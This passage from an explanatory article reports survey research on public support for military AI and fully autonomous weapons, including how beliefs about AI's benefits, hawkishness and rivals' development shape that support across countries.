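Jungherr and colleagues found that each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses together, and each extra point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more. Believing on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. The public therefore backs a ban on such weapons to some extent, but is much less supportive of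 restricting software like Maven. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries, so governments with very different policies face broadly similar public opinion.

Opposition may also depend on what rivals do. In two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people worried that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they expected other states to build it anyway, although the survey cannot confirm this.

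If Horowitz's result holds elsewhere, one army's use of autonomous weapons could weaken public opposition in other countries, even where governments condemn that use. The nine-country survey took place before the Iran war and the strike on Zaporizhzhia, and it left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have the most direct experience of these weapons. Repeating the survey would show whether those events made people more afraid of the weapons or more eager to have them.
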